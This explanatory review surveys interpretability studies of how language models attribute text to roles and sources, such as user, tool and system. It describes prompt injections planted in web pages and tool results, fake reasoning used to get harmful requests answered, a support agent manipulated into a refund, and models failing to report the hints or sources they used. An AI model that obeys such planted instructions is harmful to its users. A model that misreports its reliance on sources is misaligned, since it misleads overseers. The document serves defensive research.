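The score of a longer text is the average over its tokens. A user score of 85% is the probability assigned by the probe, not the model's confidence that a user wrote the text. The probabilities for all the roles must add up to 100%, so a text that resembles none of them still gets high scores for some.

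Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it recognised both the tags around new web text and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. The web text is the better test of whether a probe detects tags, because in real conversations the style and the tag nearly always agree, so a probe could pass by responding to either.

### When style and tags disagree

The main demonstration uses a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. It measures the scores for the same words with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags.

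| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's reasoning, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's replies, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the right-hand column, the reasoning text kept its high reasoning score and had a user score of only 2%. If the scores followed the tags, that column would show almost no reasoning. Something about the text itself, presumably its style, affected the activations much as a reasoning tag does.

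One conversation is a small sample, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open models. They kept the messages that people had written, had each model write its own replies, and then put everything inside tool tags. This resembles the situation of an agent that retrieves a page containing something that sounds like a user. The figures are for the user-written text:

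| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The models' own replies kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% when placed inside tool tags. Results for other layers were similar, so the tag did not regain its influence later in the computation.

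The table shows that the tags had some effect, although Ye and colleagues sometimes describe them as ignored. The tool score rose in every model, and a large change in the odds can look small when percentages are close to 100%. For gpt-oss-20b, the odds in favour of the user role fell from about 330:1 to about 7:1, so the tag clearly affected the model, though the style still outweighed it. For gpt-oss-120b, the odds fell only from 7.5:1 to 5.8:1.

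A high user score inside tool tags can still be correct about authorship. In these tests, real users had written the messages and gpt-oss-20b had written the reasoning about tomatoes, so the scores matched the true authors and the tags were wrong. A test can show that the model misidentifies authors only if the style is false as well. Ye and colleagues tested this with user messages containing another model's imitations of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning. Rewriting the same content in ordinary prose lowered the score to 29%.

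Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. The evidence is compatible with that, but it is also compatible with two separate features. A probe measures activations along only one direction per role, so two features would produce similar scores if both had some effect along that direction. The reasoning results may also be less general than the user results. In their plain-language account, Ye and colleagues note that a linear probe could separate user text from assistant text in every model they tested, but could separate reasoning in fewer of them. gpt-oss-20b kept all the roles apart unusually well.

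### Position and statements about the speaker

Position affected the system score more than the tag did. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into the prompt. Untagged text at the very start had a system score close to 100%, although it was ordinary conversation. The score then fell almost steadily further into the prompt, and the tagged system message did not restore it, scoring only about 5%. Even when the system message came first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next.

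The probe can't have learned to associate early positions with the system role, because every passage in its training data appeared at the same positions under every tag. The association must come from the language model. This fits the position shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. But gpt-oss-20b is designed to receive its standard system message at the start of every prompt, so a system message in the middle is unfamiliar input. Ye and colleagues ran this test on no other model, and they note that developers differ widely in how they train models on system prompts.

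Stating who is speaking can also change the scores. Ye and colleagues placed the same request in a web page 212 times, with different text around it each time. Some versions attributed the request to the user, others to a tool or the assistant, and some didn't mention a speaker. The researchers measured only the request's tokens, so any difference in its user score had to come from the surrounding text. Versions that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

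The heading on the forum post may therefore change how the model represents the sentences that follow, as well as adding a false claim to the input.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Ye and colleagues used these pages in 1,000 trials with an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, measuring the user score before the model began responding to the page. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have carried out the planted request. It did so in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

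The stated speaker could influence both the score and the agent's behaviour, so they also ran a regression with the stated speaker and the score as predictors. For the same stated speaker, a 10-percentage-point increase in the user score was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of compliance. At the same score, naming the user instead of the assistant was associated with 2.3 times the odds. The probe therefore picked up something beyond the wording of the statement, but missed part of the statement's effect. Whether the scores reflect a cause of compliance is disputed. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results but could not settle the question.

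The scores also help predict the outcome of ordinary conflicts between instructions. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues' benchmark and used the ratio of system score to user score to predict whether the system message or the user would win. The AUC was 0.74, meaning that the prediction ranked a randomly chosen case in which the user won above one in which the user lost 74% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and prediction from the number of tokens gave 0.59.

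Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4. They compared harmless prompts with prompts containing planted instructions, and kept apart the instructions that the model had followed and those it had not. The table shows AUCs for three of the five signals they tested:

| Signal | Qwen3.6, followed | Qwen3.6, not followed | Gemma-4, followed | Gemma-4, not followed |
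| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System score | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Shift of attention away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to detect planted instructions | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The system score was higher for instructions that succeeded, which supports the link between role scores and behaviour in other models. But the difference was small on Gemma-4, and on both models the shift of attention predicted success better. The probe trained to detect planted instructions was best at finding the ones that failed, so detecting such an instruction is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it.

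### Readable signals that do not control the answer

Other researchers have used probes to predict which side wins a conflict, instead of which role a text seems to have. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user. Their best probe used the activations just before the reply and predicted the winner with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 80%. The model is about to act on the outcome at that point, so it isn't surprising that a probe can read it. The result doesn't show that the model recognised the system message as having authority.

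Researchers can test whether a signal in a model's activations affects its reply by changing that signal. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this by adding directions, which are patterns of increases and decreases across thousands of activation values, while the model answered prompts from four of their conflicts. Without any change, 13.2% of the coherent replies followed the system message. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. Adding the average of four directions, each fitted to one conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

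Similarity between directions can be misleading too. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted directions to the same conflicts with three standard methods. The directions from all three methods separated the outcomes well, yet the average cosines between them were only 0.02 to 0.30.

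This affects how to read *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), which used the same model to compare system–user conflicts with social conflicts like those in Geng and colleagues' test, where both instructions are in the user message. The direction for system–user conflicts had a cosine of about zero with those for social conflicts, and Zeng takes this as evidence that the model represents them separately. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence here because the directions for three kinds of social authority, found with the same method, resembled each other. But those prompts also shared a layout, which may explain part of the resemblance.

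### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra used interventions of this kind on five families of open-weight models to test whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user depend on the same internal signal. Each trivia question had one correct and one wrong option and appeared in three forms: without a source, with a note saying that a verified source gave the correct answer, and with a note saying that it gave the wrong one. In another version, a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the wrong answer.

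Endorsements from the source and from the user often had very different effects. In GPT-OSS-20B, the wrong answer became 79.3 points more common when the source endorsed it and 20.8 points more common when the user did. Qwen3.5-27B responded almost equally to both.

Kumar and Chopra then computed directions from average activations at a chosen layer and token position:

source direction = average with the wrong source − average with no source

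user direction = average with the wrong user claim − average with no source

authority direction = (average with the correct source − average with no source) + (average with the wrong source − average with no source)

They scaled each direction to a length of 1. The authority direction includes correct endorsements so that it doesn't simply represent a wrong answer.

They first added the authority direction to questions without a source. At the strongest setting for each model, this changed 58.8% of previously correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 32.7% in GPT-OSS, 19.0% in OLMo-2 and 16.1% in Qwen3.5. Random directions had almost no effect, so the effect evidently depends on the direction added. However, these prompts contained no endorsement for the model to defer to. Each question had only two options, so anything that weakened the model's use of its own knowledge would also lead it to choose the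 wrong option. A tester could check for this by adding the direction to questions the model gets wrong and seeing whether it switches to the correct option about as often.

Removing a direction is a more specific test, because the endorsement stays in the prompt:

new activations = old activations − (overlap with the direction × the direction)

With two numbers instead of thousands, removing the horizontal direction from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Kumar and Chopra removed the source direction, the user direction and, as a control, a direction for the model's usual assistant persona. The table shows the change in how often each model gave the endorsed wrong answer:

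| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the answer | User endorses the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

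Removing the user direction left most of the deference to the source intact. If agreeing with users and deferring to a source depended on one signal, removing either direction should have reduced both. Kumar and Chopra conclude that the two tendencies are not interchangeable. A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with users can't assume that it will also resist a misleading source, and needs to test for both.

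The separation is clearest in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did, so the source direction affects both tendencies in that model. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did, and Kumar and Chopra leave that model out of their conclusion. In Gemma-4, the fitted direction tracked how strongly a note endorsed an answer, but adding or removing it did not reliably change the answers.

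The source and user directions have different effects even though they are almost parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. In GPT-OSS the cosine is 0.995. If the source's endorsement moved the activations only along the source direction, removing the user direction would shorten that movement by about 90%, because √(1 − 0.995²) is roughly 0.1. Yet removing the user direction reduced deference to the source by only 9.4 points, while removing the source direction reduced it by 77.5. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that the small difference between them accounts for the effect of who made it. They did not isolate the shared part, so this remains a guess. A tester could check it by separately removing the shared part and the part unique to each direction.

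Kumar and Chopra used a separate method to test whether the difference in attribution matters. Their prompts used a cue to name the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. From 800 questions, they computed how the activations differed between the two kinds of cue, after removing what the cues had in common. They then added this difference to the activations at the cue's tokens in prompts with 512 other questions, without changing any words.

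In GPT-OSS, the wrong answer was more probable than the correct one 50.0 percentage points more often when the speaker was the source than when it was the user. Shifting the source's prompts towards the user lowered that rate by 30.5 points, and shifting the user's prompts towards the source raised it by 32.0 points. In all three models Kumar and Chopra tested, shifting towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap. These results are stronger evidence than the removals, because Kumar and Chopra fixed the settings for the shifts before using the new questions, but chose the removal settings that had the largest effects.

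It is less clear what the shift represents. The label "verified expert source" differs from "user" in credibility as well as identity, and Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the shift may change more than who the speaker is. Testing verified and unverified versions of both speakers would show whether the models separate users from other sources or just strong endorsements from weak ones.

The two tendencies also overlap. Kumar and Chopra fitted the authority direction to sources, but adding it also made the models give in more often to a user who kept repeating a false assumption. GPT-OSS gave in in 91% of conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 in 63%, up from 45%. The 91% figure may be too high, because in the one example they print, the later replies became repetitive loops, which counted as giving in.

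They also put the wrong endorsement into a system message or a block of retrieved text. Removing the source direction still lowered the rate of wrong answers by 20 to 31 points in four model families, while removing the user direction lowered it by 4 to 5. Before any removal, the models gave the endorsed answer less often with the endorsement in either place than with the note beside the question. GPT-OSS and OLMo-2 gave it slightly more often when the endorsement was in the system message than in the retrieved text, and Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 did the opposite. The prompts only imitated retrieval, but the results give no sign that the models share a preference for the system channel when deciding what to believe.

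When a source endorsed a wrong answer, removing the authority direction cut Qwen3.5's wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. Removal might therefore help protect the support assistant, but the assistant also needs to accept the company's help page when its own memory is wrong. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source after the removal.

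## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

Kumar and Chopra edited activations directly, but most tests of source authority change only the prompt and record the output. Suppose the support assistant gives the return period as 90 days in 60% of runs when the forum post has its "verified" heading, and in 35% when a tester deletes the heading. Because the tester decided which runs had the heading and changed nothing else in the prompts, the heading must have caused the 25-point difference, given enough runs to rule out chance.

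This is a causal finding, and it requires no access to the model's activations. But it covers only the model, question and layout tested, and it gives the heading's total effect without showing how that effect came about. Similarly, in Zhu's M1 test, moving a claim between system text and a document changed how often models disclosed a string. Zhu calls this evidence "causal at the prompt-construction level" but says it does not prove that an internal circuit attributes text to sources.

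### Different processes with the same output

If the assistant starts a refund because the forum post asks for one, at least three processes could be responsible. The last row of the table instead gives another reason why the remedy, a notice about sources, might stop the refund.

| Possible process | What the model does | A result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken source | Takes the post's request for the customer's | A clearer role signal leaves compliance unchanged |
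| Disregarded hierarchy | Identifies the request as retrieved text and acts on it anyway | A clearer role signal, with no new rule, stops the compliance |
| Salience | Gives more weight to whatever follows a prominent heading | A nonsense heading of the same length and format has no effect |
| Stronger instruction | Reads the notice as a firmer ban, not as information about sources | An equally emphatic ban that omits sources works less well |

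A model's outputs alone rarely show whether it mistook the source of a text or identified the source correctly and disregarded the hierarchy. Ye and colleagues tried to design a behavioural test in which an attack would succeed only if the model mistook the source. They put text imitating a model's reasoning in user messages, with either a plausible or an absurd argument for answering a harmful request. The absurd arguments worked 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models took the text for their own reasoning, because the models would have examined and rejected an absurd argument from someone else. However, a model that never checks arguments written in this style, whoever wrote them, would behave the same way.

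Changing the role signal without changing the words is more informative. When Zverev and colleagues encoded a request in the data with the embeddings normally used for instructions, their model followed the request almost twice as often. A model that always identified the source and ignored it would have followed the request equally often in both cases.

Controls for salience have produced different results on different models. In Zhu's disclosure test on Qwen3.5-397B, a nonsense label had almost no effect, so salience can explain very little of the permission label's effect. On Llama-3-8B, a made-up word raised adoption more than any real label did.

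Zhu acknowledges that a notice stating the boundary between system and document text may clarify the source or simply strengthen the system's instruction. M1 used the notice only when the authority claim was in the document. Adding it to prompts where the claim really does come from the system could separate these explanations. Without the notice, Gemini disclosed the string in 87% of such trials. That rate should stay about the same if the notice only clarifies who wrote what, but drop if it works as a firmer ban.

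Resistance is just as ambiguous. A model may ignore a planted request because it recognises the text as a tool result, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. Charles Ye, first author of the role-confusion paper, raises this problem on the forum LessWrong under the name charlescye. Models can resist somewhat better when prompted to look for planted instructions, but Ye finds it unclear whether they perceive roles better or just notice suspicious text.

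A model's results may also come from more than one process. DeepSeek's 25% disclosure rate in M1 is an average over 200 trials, and the model could have misidentified the source in some and ignored the rule in others.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Evidence about internal processes varies in strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest, assuming that each test has good controls.

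| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own report | What the model says it relied on | Whether it did |
| Outputs in a matched contrast | The cue changes the answer | By what process |
| Probabilities before the answer | The cue shifts the model's preference, even if the answer stays the same | By what process |
| Interaction scores | Some pieces of text have a joint effect on the output | Whether the model combines them internally |
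| Activation probes | Information about the source is present in the activations | Whether the model uses it |
| Interventions on activations | Changing a particular part of the activations changes the output | Whether the unaltered model uses that part in the same way |

The order reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on the internal process, not how reliable a particular study is, so a matched contrast with 500 questions can support a firmer conclusion than an intervention on 16 prompts. Interaction scores rank only slightly above single probabilities because they also compare outputs under different prompts, as in the audit by Liao and colleagues.

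### Reports and citations

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning models mention hints they have used. They added the answer to multiple-choice questions in several ways, including as metadata attached to the question, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model's failure to mention a source is therefore only weak evidence that the source had no effect. Young's study of 12 open models, described above, later used the same basic design.

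Citations are a more formal kind of report, and they can be wrong about where an answer came from even when the cited page agrees with that answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing a value, usually a date, in the passages a model had retrieved and then asking the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

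Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of these claims still had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. An automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish the two groups. This is expected in ordinary use, because a model that remembers the right date can easily find a passage that contains it.

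In this test, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Some answers that looked like memory may therefore have come from the model rejecting an implausible date, and it might still have relied on the original passage, whose date was not implausible. Giving the same answer after the passage is changed doesn't show that the original passage played no part, because when a passage and the model's memory agree, either may be enough to produce the answer.

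Abbas and colleagues could infer almost nothing about a disputed value's origin from its probability when the passages were in the prompt. But the change in the model's certainty when they removed the passages separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.88.

But this comparison mostly detects what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of those 220. A tester who assumed that the model answered from memory whenever it could would usually have been wrong.

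### Does a declared role work only through perceived role?

Ye and colleagues make the strongest claim about an internal process. They argue that perceiving the wrong role causes models to obey planted instructions. In their experiment with declared roles, they kept a request fixed and varied the speaker named in the text around it. The request's user score and the models' compliance rose together.

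That correlation does not establish a cause. In reply to a critic on LessWrong, charlescye compared the experiment to an instrumental-variable study. Economists use this method when they can't set the supposed cause directly but can randomly change something that influences it.

For example, researchers can't force students to attend tutoring, but they can send invitations to a random half. In an invented case, the invitation raises attendance by 40 percentage points and the average grade by 2 points. The calculation is:

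effect of attending = effect of the invitation on grades ÷ effect of the invitation on attendance

This gives 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. This estimate is correct only if the invitation affects grades through attendance alone, a condition called the exclusion restriction. If the invitation also prompts some students to study at home, and this accounts for 1 of the 2 points, attending is worth only 2.5 points. The attendance and grade figures are the same in both cases.

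In Ye's argument, the declared role is the instrument, the perceived role is the treatment and compliance is the outcome. Two of the method's conditions seem to hold, since Ye and colleagues assigned the surrounding texts at random and the texts clearly changed the user score. The disputed condition is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the declared role affect compliance only through the perceived role.

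Ye argues by elimination that the perceived role causes compliance. Compliance can't have caused the user score, since the researchers measured the score first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false declarations and lead to compliance. According to Ye, any realistic candidate would be the perceived role itself or a component of it.

This overlooks a simpler possibility, that the declaration itself raises the user score and also affects compliance by another route. The model might correctly identify the text as part of a web page but believe the page's statement that the user wants the request carried out. Similarly, an employee might believe a stranger's letter that says "your manager has approved this" without thinking that the manager wrote it. The surrounding text could also make a request stand out, or make it look like a current task instead of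 an old record.

Ye could reply that looking like a current task is part of looking like user text. But if "perceived role" includes everything a user tag brings about, the claim is only that some effect of user tags leads to compliance, and that effect need not be a belief about who is speaking.

The paper's regression suggests that naming a source may also affect compliance by a route other than the user score. At the same user score, naming the user instead of the assistant still raised the odds of compliance. Naming a tool cut the odds to about 0.53 times those for the assistant, so the odds were about 4.4 times as high for the user as for a tool.

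An imperfect probe could produce the same result. If a declaration changes the model's perception more than the probe detects, the regression will attribute the effect of the undetected change to the declaration itself. A better test would use a harmless request and have the page report the user's wish in the third person. If compliance rose while the request's user score stayed low at every layer, the report would probably be affecting compliance by another route. If compliance rose only when the score did, that would support Ye's account.

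### A replication and its failed controls

Mogford, the critic, repeated parts of the study on the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tried to change the perceived role inside the model, using 16 harmful questions. Each question came with a user message containing either imitation reasoning or the same argument in plainer prose. The imitations succeeded on 12 questions and the plain versions on 4.

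Mogford first used steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations without changing the text. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but hardly affected compliance. Even when the imitations and the plain versions both scored about 0.93, the imitations succeeded on 12 questions and the plain versions on 4. This initially seemed to be good evidence that the model does not act on what the probe measures.

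A null result means little unless the method can change behaviour, which a positive control checks by making a change that should work. Mogford used the same setup to steer along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attempts. Steering the plain versions towards compliance changed their successes from 4 to 3, and steering the imitations towards refusal changed theirs from 12 to 10. Since even this direction had little effect, the failure of the reasoning direction was uninformative, and Mogford withdrew the conclusion based on it.

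The small sample made the problem worse. With 16 pairs, the exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six questions change in the same direction. An effect of 20 or 30 percentage points could easily go undetected.

The second method was activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Mogford replaced the activations of the imitation reasoning with those of the plain version at three layers, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Patching passed its positive control but failed a test of specificity, because a random change of the same size reduced successes just as much. Amplifying only the part that the role probe reads did no better than amplifying a random part. Any sufficiently large disturbance seemed to break the attack, so the result could not be attributed to the role information.

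Mogford gives two other reasons to doubt that the probe measures a cause. The first is that about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lies outside what the probe reads. But rewriting a text changes much that has nothing to do with compliance, and a small part of the difference can still be decisive. Kumar and Chopra found that directions with cosines above 0.9 had very different effects. The second reason is that the score stops predicting success when the style is fixed, which Ye attributes to too little variation in the scores within each style.

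Ye accepts that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the model's role feature, not the cause itself. Early results from steering along that direction looked good but were not robust, so both sides agree that steering has not settled the question of mechanism. They disagree about whether the experiment with declared roles can settle it without a working intervention.

### Interventions with better controls

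Later studies used larger samples and stricter controls. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered five open models as they read tool results with planted instructions. The main direction for each model came from the difference between instructions it had followed and ones it had resisted. The test required that subtracting this direction reduce compliance and that adding it increase compliance. The second requirement is useful because random damage can easily stop a model from making a particular tool call but seldom causes it to make one.

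Adding the direction increased compliance on four of the five models, for example from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already complied every time, so its compliance could not increase. Random directions of the same size never increased compliance.

Russinovich also steered along an axis that separates user text from tool text. This changed how often planted instructions succeeded on gpt-oss-20b. Steering along the same axis at a comparable strength had no such effect on Qwen3-30B, although steering along the direction built from behaviour did. The null result on Qwen is more informative than Mogford's because steering was shown to work on that model. The positive result on gpt-oss-20b does not contradict Mogford's null result, since Mogford steered along a reasoning direction and tested a different kind of attack.

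The scores complicate the idea that the model mistakes where the text came from. On gpt-oss-20b, the planted text looked more like a tool result than the genuine record beside it did in 96% of samples. Yet the instructions that succeeded had higher user scores than those that failed at all 12 layers examined. The user score can therefore help predict compliance even when the planted text looks less like user text than its surroundings do. On Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success.

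A direction can also predict an outcome without controlling it. Russinovich found a direction that cleanly separated held-out attacks, but when the model was steered along it, the attack success rate stayed at about 30%.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, measured where a role signal becomes readable and where changing it affects behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, their probe distinguished commands given as instructions to carry out from commands given as data to summarise, with an AUC of 0.92. They reversed the link between role and formatting when testing the probe, so it could not have relied on quotation marks. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

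They then patched activations from requests for a weather tool into requests for a calculator, replacing only the part along the role direction. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%.

These figures are not strong evidence that the role signal controls the choice, because both prompts were ordinary user requests that differed only in the tool they required. If exchanging activations along the role direction makes the model choose the weather tool for a calculation, that direction must also carry information about the coming action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity along the direction and did not isolate role.

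Steering along the role direction had almost no effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. In its Slack tasks, planted instructions succeeded in 34.6% of Qwen's runs, and steering along either the role direction or a random one didn't change that rate much. Steering along a direction fitted to successful and failed attacks in that setting lowered the rate to 21.2%. Directions fitted to one setting worked poorly in others, so even an effective direction may reflect the setting as well as a general judgement about sources.

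Gupta and Tembey's evidence on newer models also bears only indirectly on Ye's claim about agents. Their role score measured how much text in a user message resembled system text, whereas Ye's claim concerns tool results that resemble user text. Gupta and Tembey describe this part of their work as exploratory.

### Does the model recognise the text and obey it anyway?

If a signal is readable before it affects behaviour, the model might be recognising a planted instruction and following it anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, come close to this view when they write that the model "knows early, acts late". They gave models the role of a customer service agent and added user messages that tried to make them abandon it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could distinguish these attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy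 at every layer. Patching average activations from runs where the model resisted into runs where it complied had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it reversed the outcome in about 92% of the compliant runs.

The early signal is weak evidence of recognition. When Wen and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking numbers, a probe at the first layer detected only 13.3% of the attacks, while one at layer 24 detected them all. The first layer apparently reflected the text's spelling more than its purpose. The probes detected attacks rather than sources, so they do not show that the model could identify who wrote a text.

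The late effect also has a simple explanation. Wen and colleagues patched activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its reply. In layers close to the output, these activations largely determine how the reply begins, whatever process produced them. Wen and colleagues therefore call layer 24 a point of leverage and do not claim that the decision occurs there.

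Their controls show that the result depends on the donor run, which supplies the replacement activations. For prompts that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, patching in the average resistant activations raised resistance from 57% to 93%, while the average compliant activations left it nearly unchanged at 54%. A random change of equal size lowered it to 15%, so the increase was specific to the resistant activations. But when the instructions were hidden in retrieved text, the average resistant activations reversed 43.3% of compliant runs, and a random change reversed the same share. Mogford encountered the same failure. In a separate pilot with 44 compliant cases, activations from cleaner, direct attacks reversed 95.5%.

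Studies with incomplete controls support only weaker conclusions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how models respond to scepticism about science, reports that patching one layer restored the neutral behaviour in half of its cases. The change was not statistically significant and the study had no clear positive control, so it concludes only that the result is consistent with a role for that layer.

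A model might also identify a source correctly at first and lose track of it later. Russinovich found signs of this in attacks that changed one value in an otherwise legitimate tool call. Probes on the prompt, including the planted text, could not predict whether the attack would succeed, but probes at the point where the model wrote the altered value could, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90. Between reading the prompt and writing that value, the model had quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it.

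The support assistant could likewise read the 90-day return period as a forum user's claim, copy the figure into its reasoning, and a few sentences later treat it as its own conclusion. A probe on the forum post would show that the assistant had identified the source correctly. A tester who looked only there might conclude that the assistant had disregarded the source, when it had lost track of the source while reasoning.
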